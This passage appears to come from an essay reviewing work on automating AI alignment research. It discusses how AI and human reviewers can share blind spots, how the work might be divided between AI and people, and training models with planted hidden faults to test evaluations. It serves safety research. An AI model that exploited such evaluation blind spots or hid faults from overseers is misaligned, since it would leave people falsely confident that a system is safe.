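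*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a more general risk that doesn't depend on cheating. Many important alignment tasks have no reliable score, so people have to judge the results. If the AI and its human reviewers miss the same systematic errors, they will be confident that a system is safe when it isn't. This resembles the divergence of a Kalman filter, except that some alignment questions have no equivalent of ground tracking to reveal the error.

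*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes dividing the work, with AI doing the tasks whose results anyone can check with a number and people deciding which numbers are worth improving. This is a sensible use of present systems, and it would free people for the harder questions. But the experts in TASTE agreed little with one another, which suggests that people will find their part difficult too.

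Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* answers the objection more directly by proposing that AI researchers spend much of their effort testing and improving evaluation methods. For example, they could train a model to have a particular hidden fault and see whether an evaluation finds it. They would know the right answer, as the Ames engineers did in their simulation. But like the simulation, such a test includes only the faults that somebody thought of, and faults that arise on their own may be harder to find.
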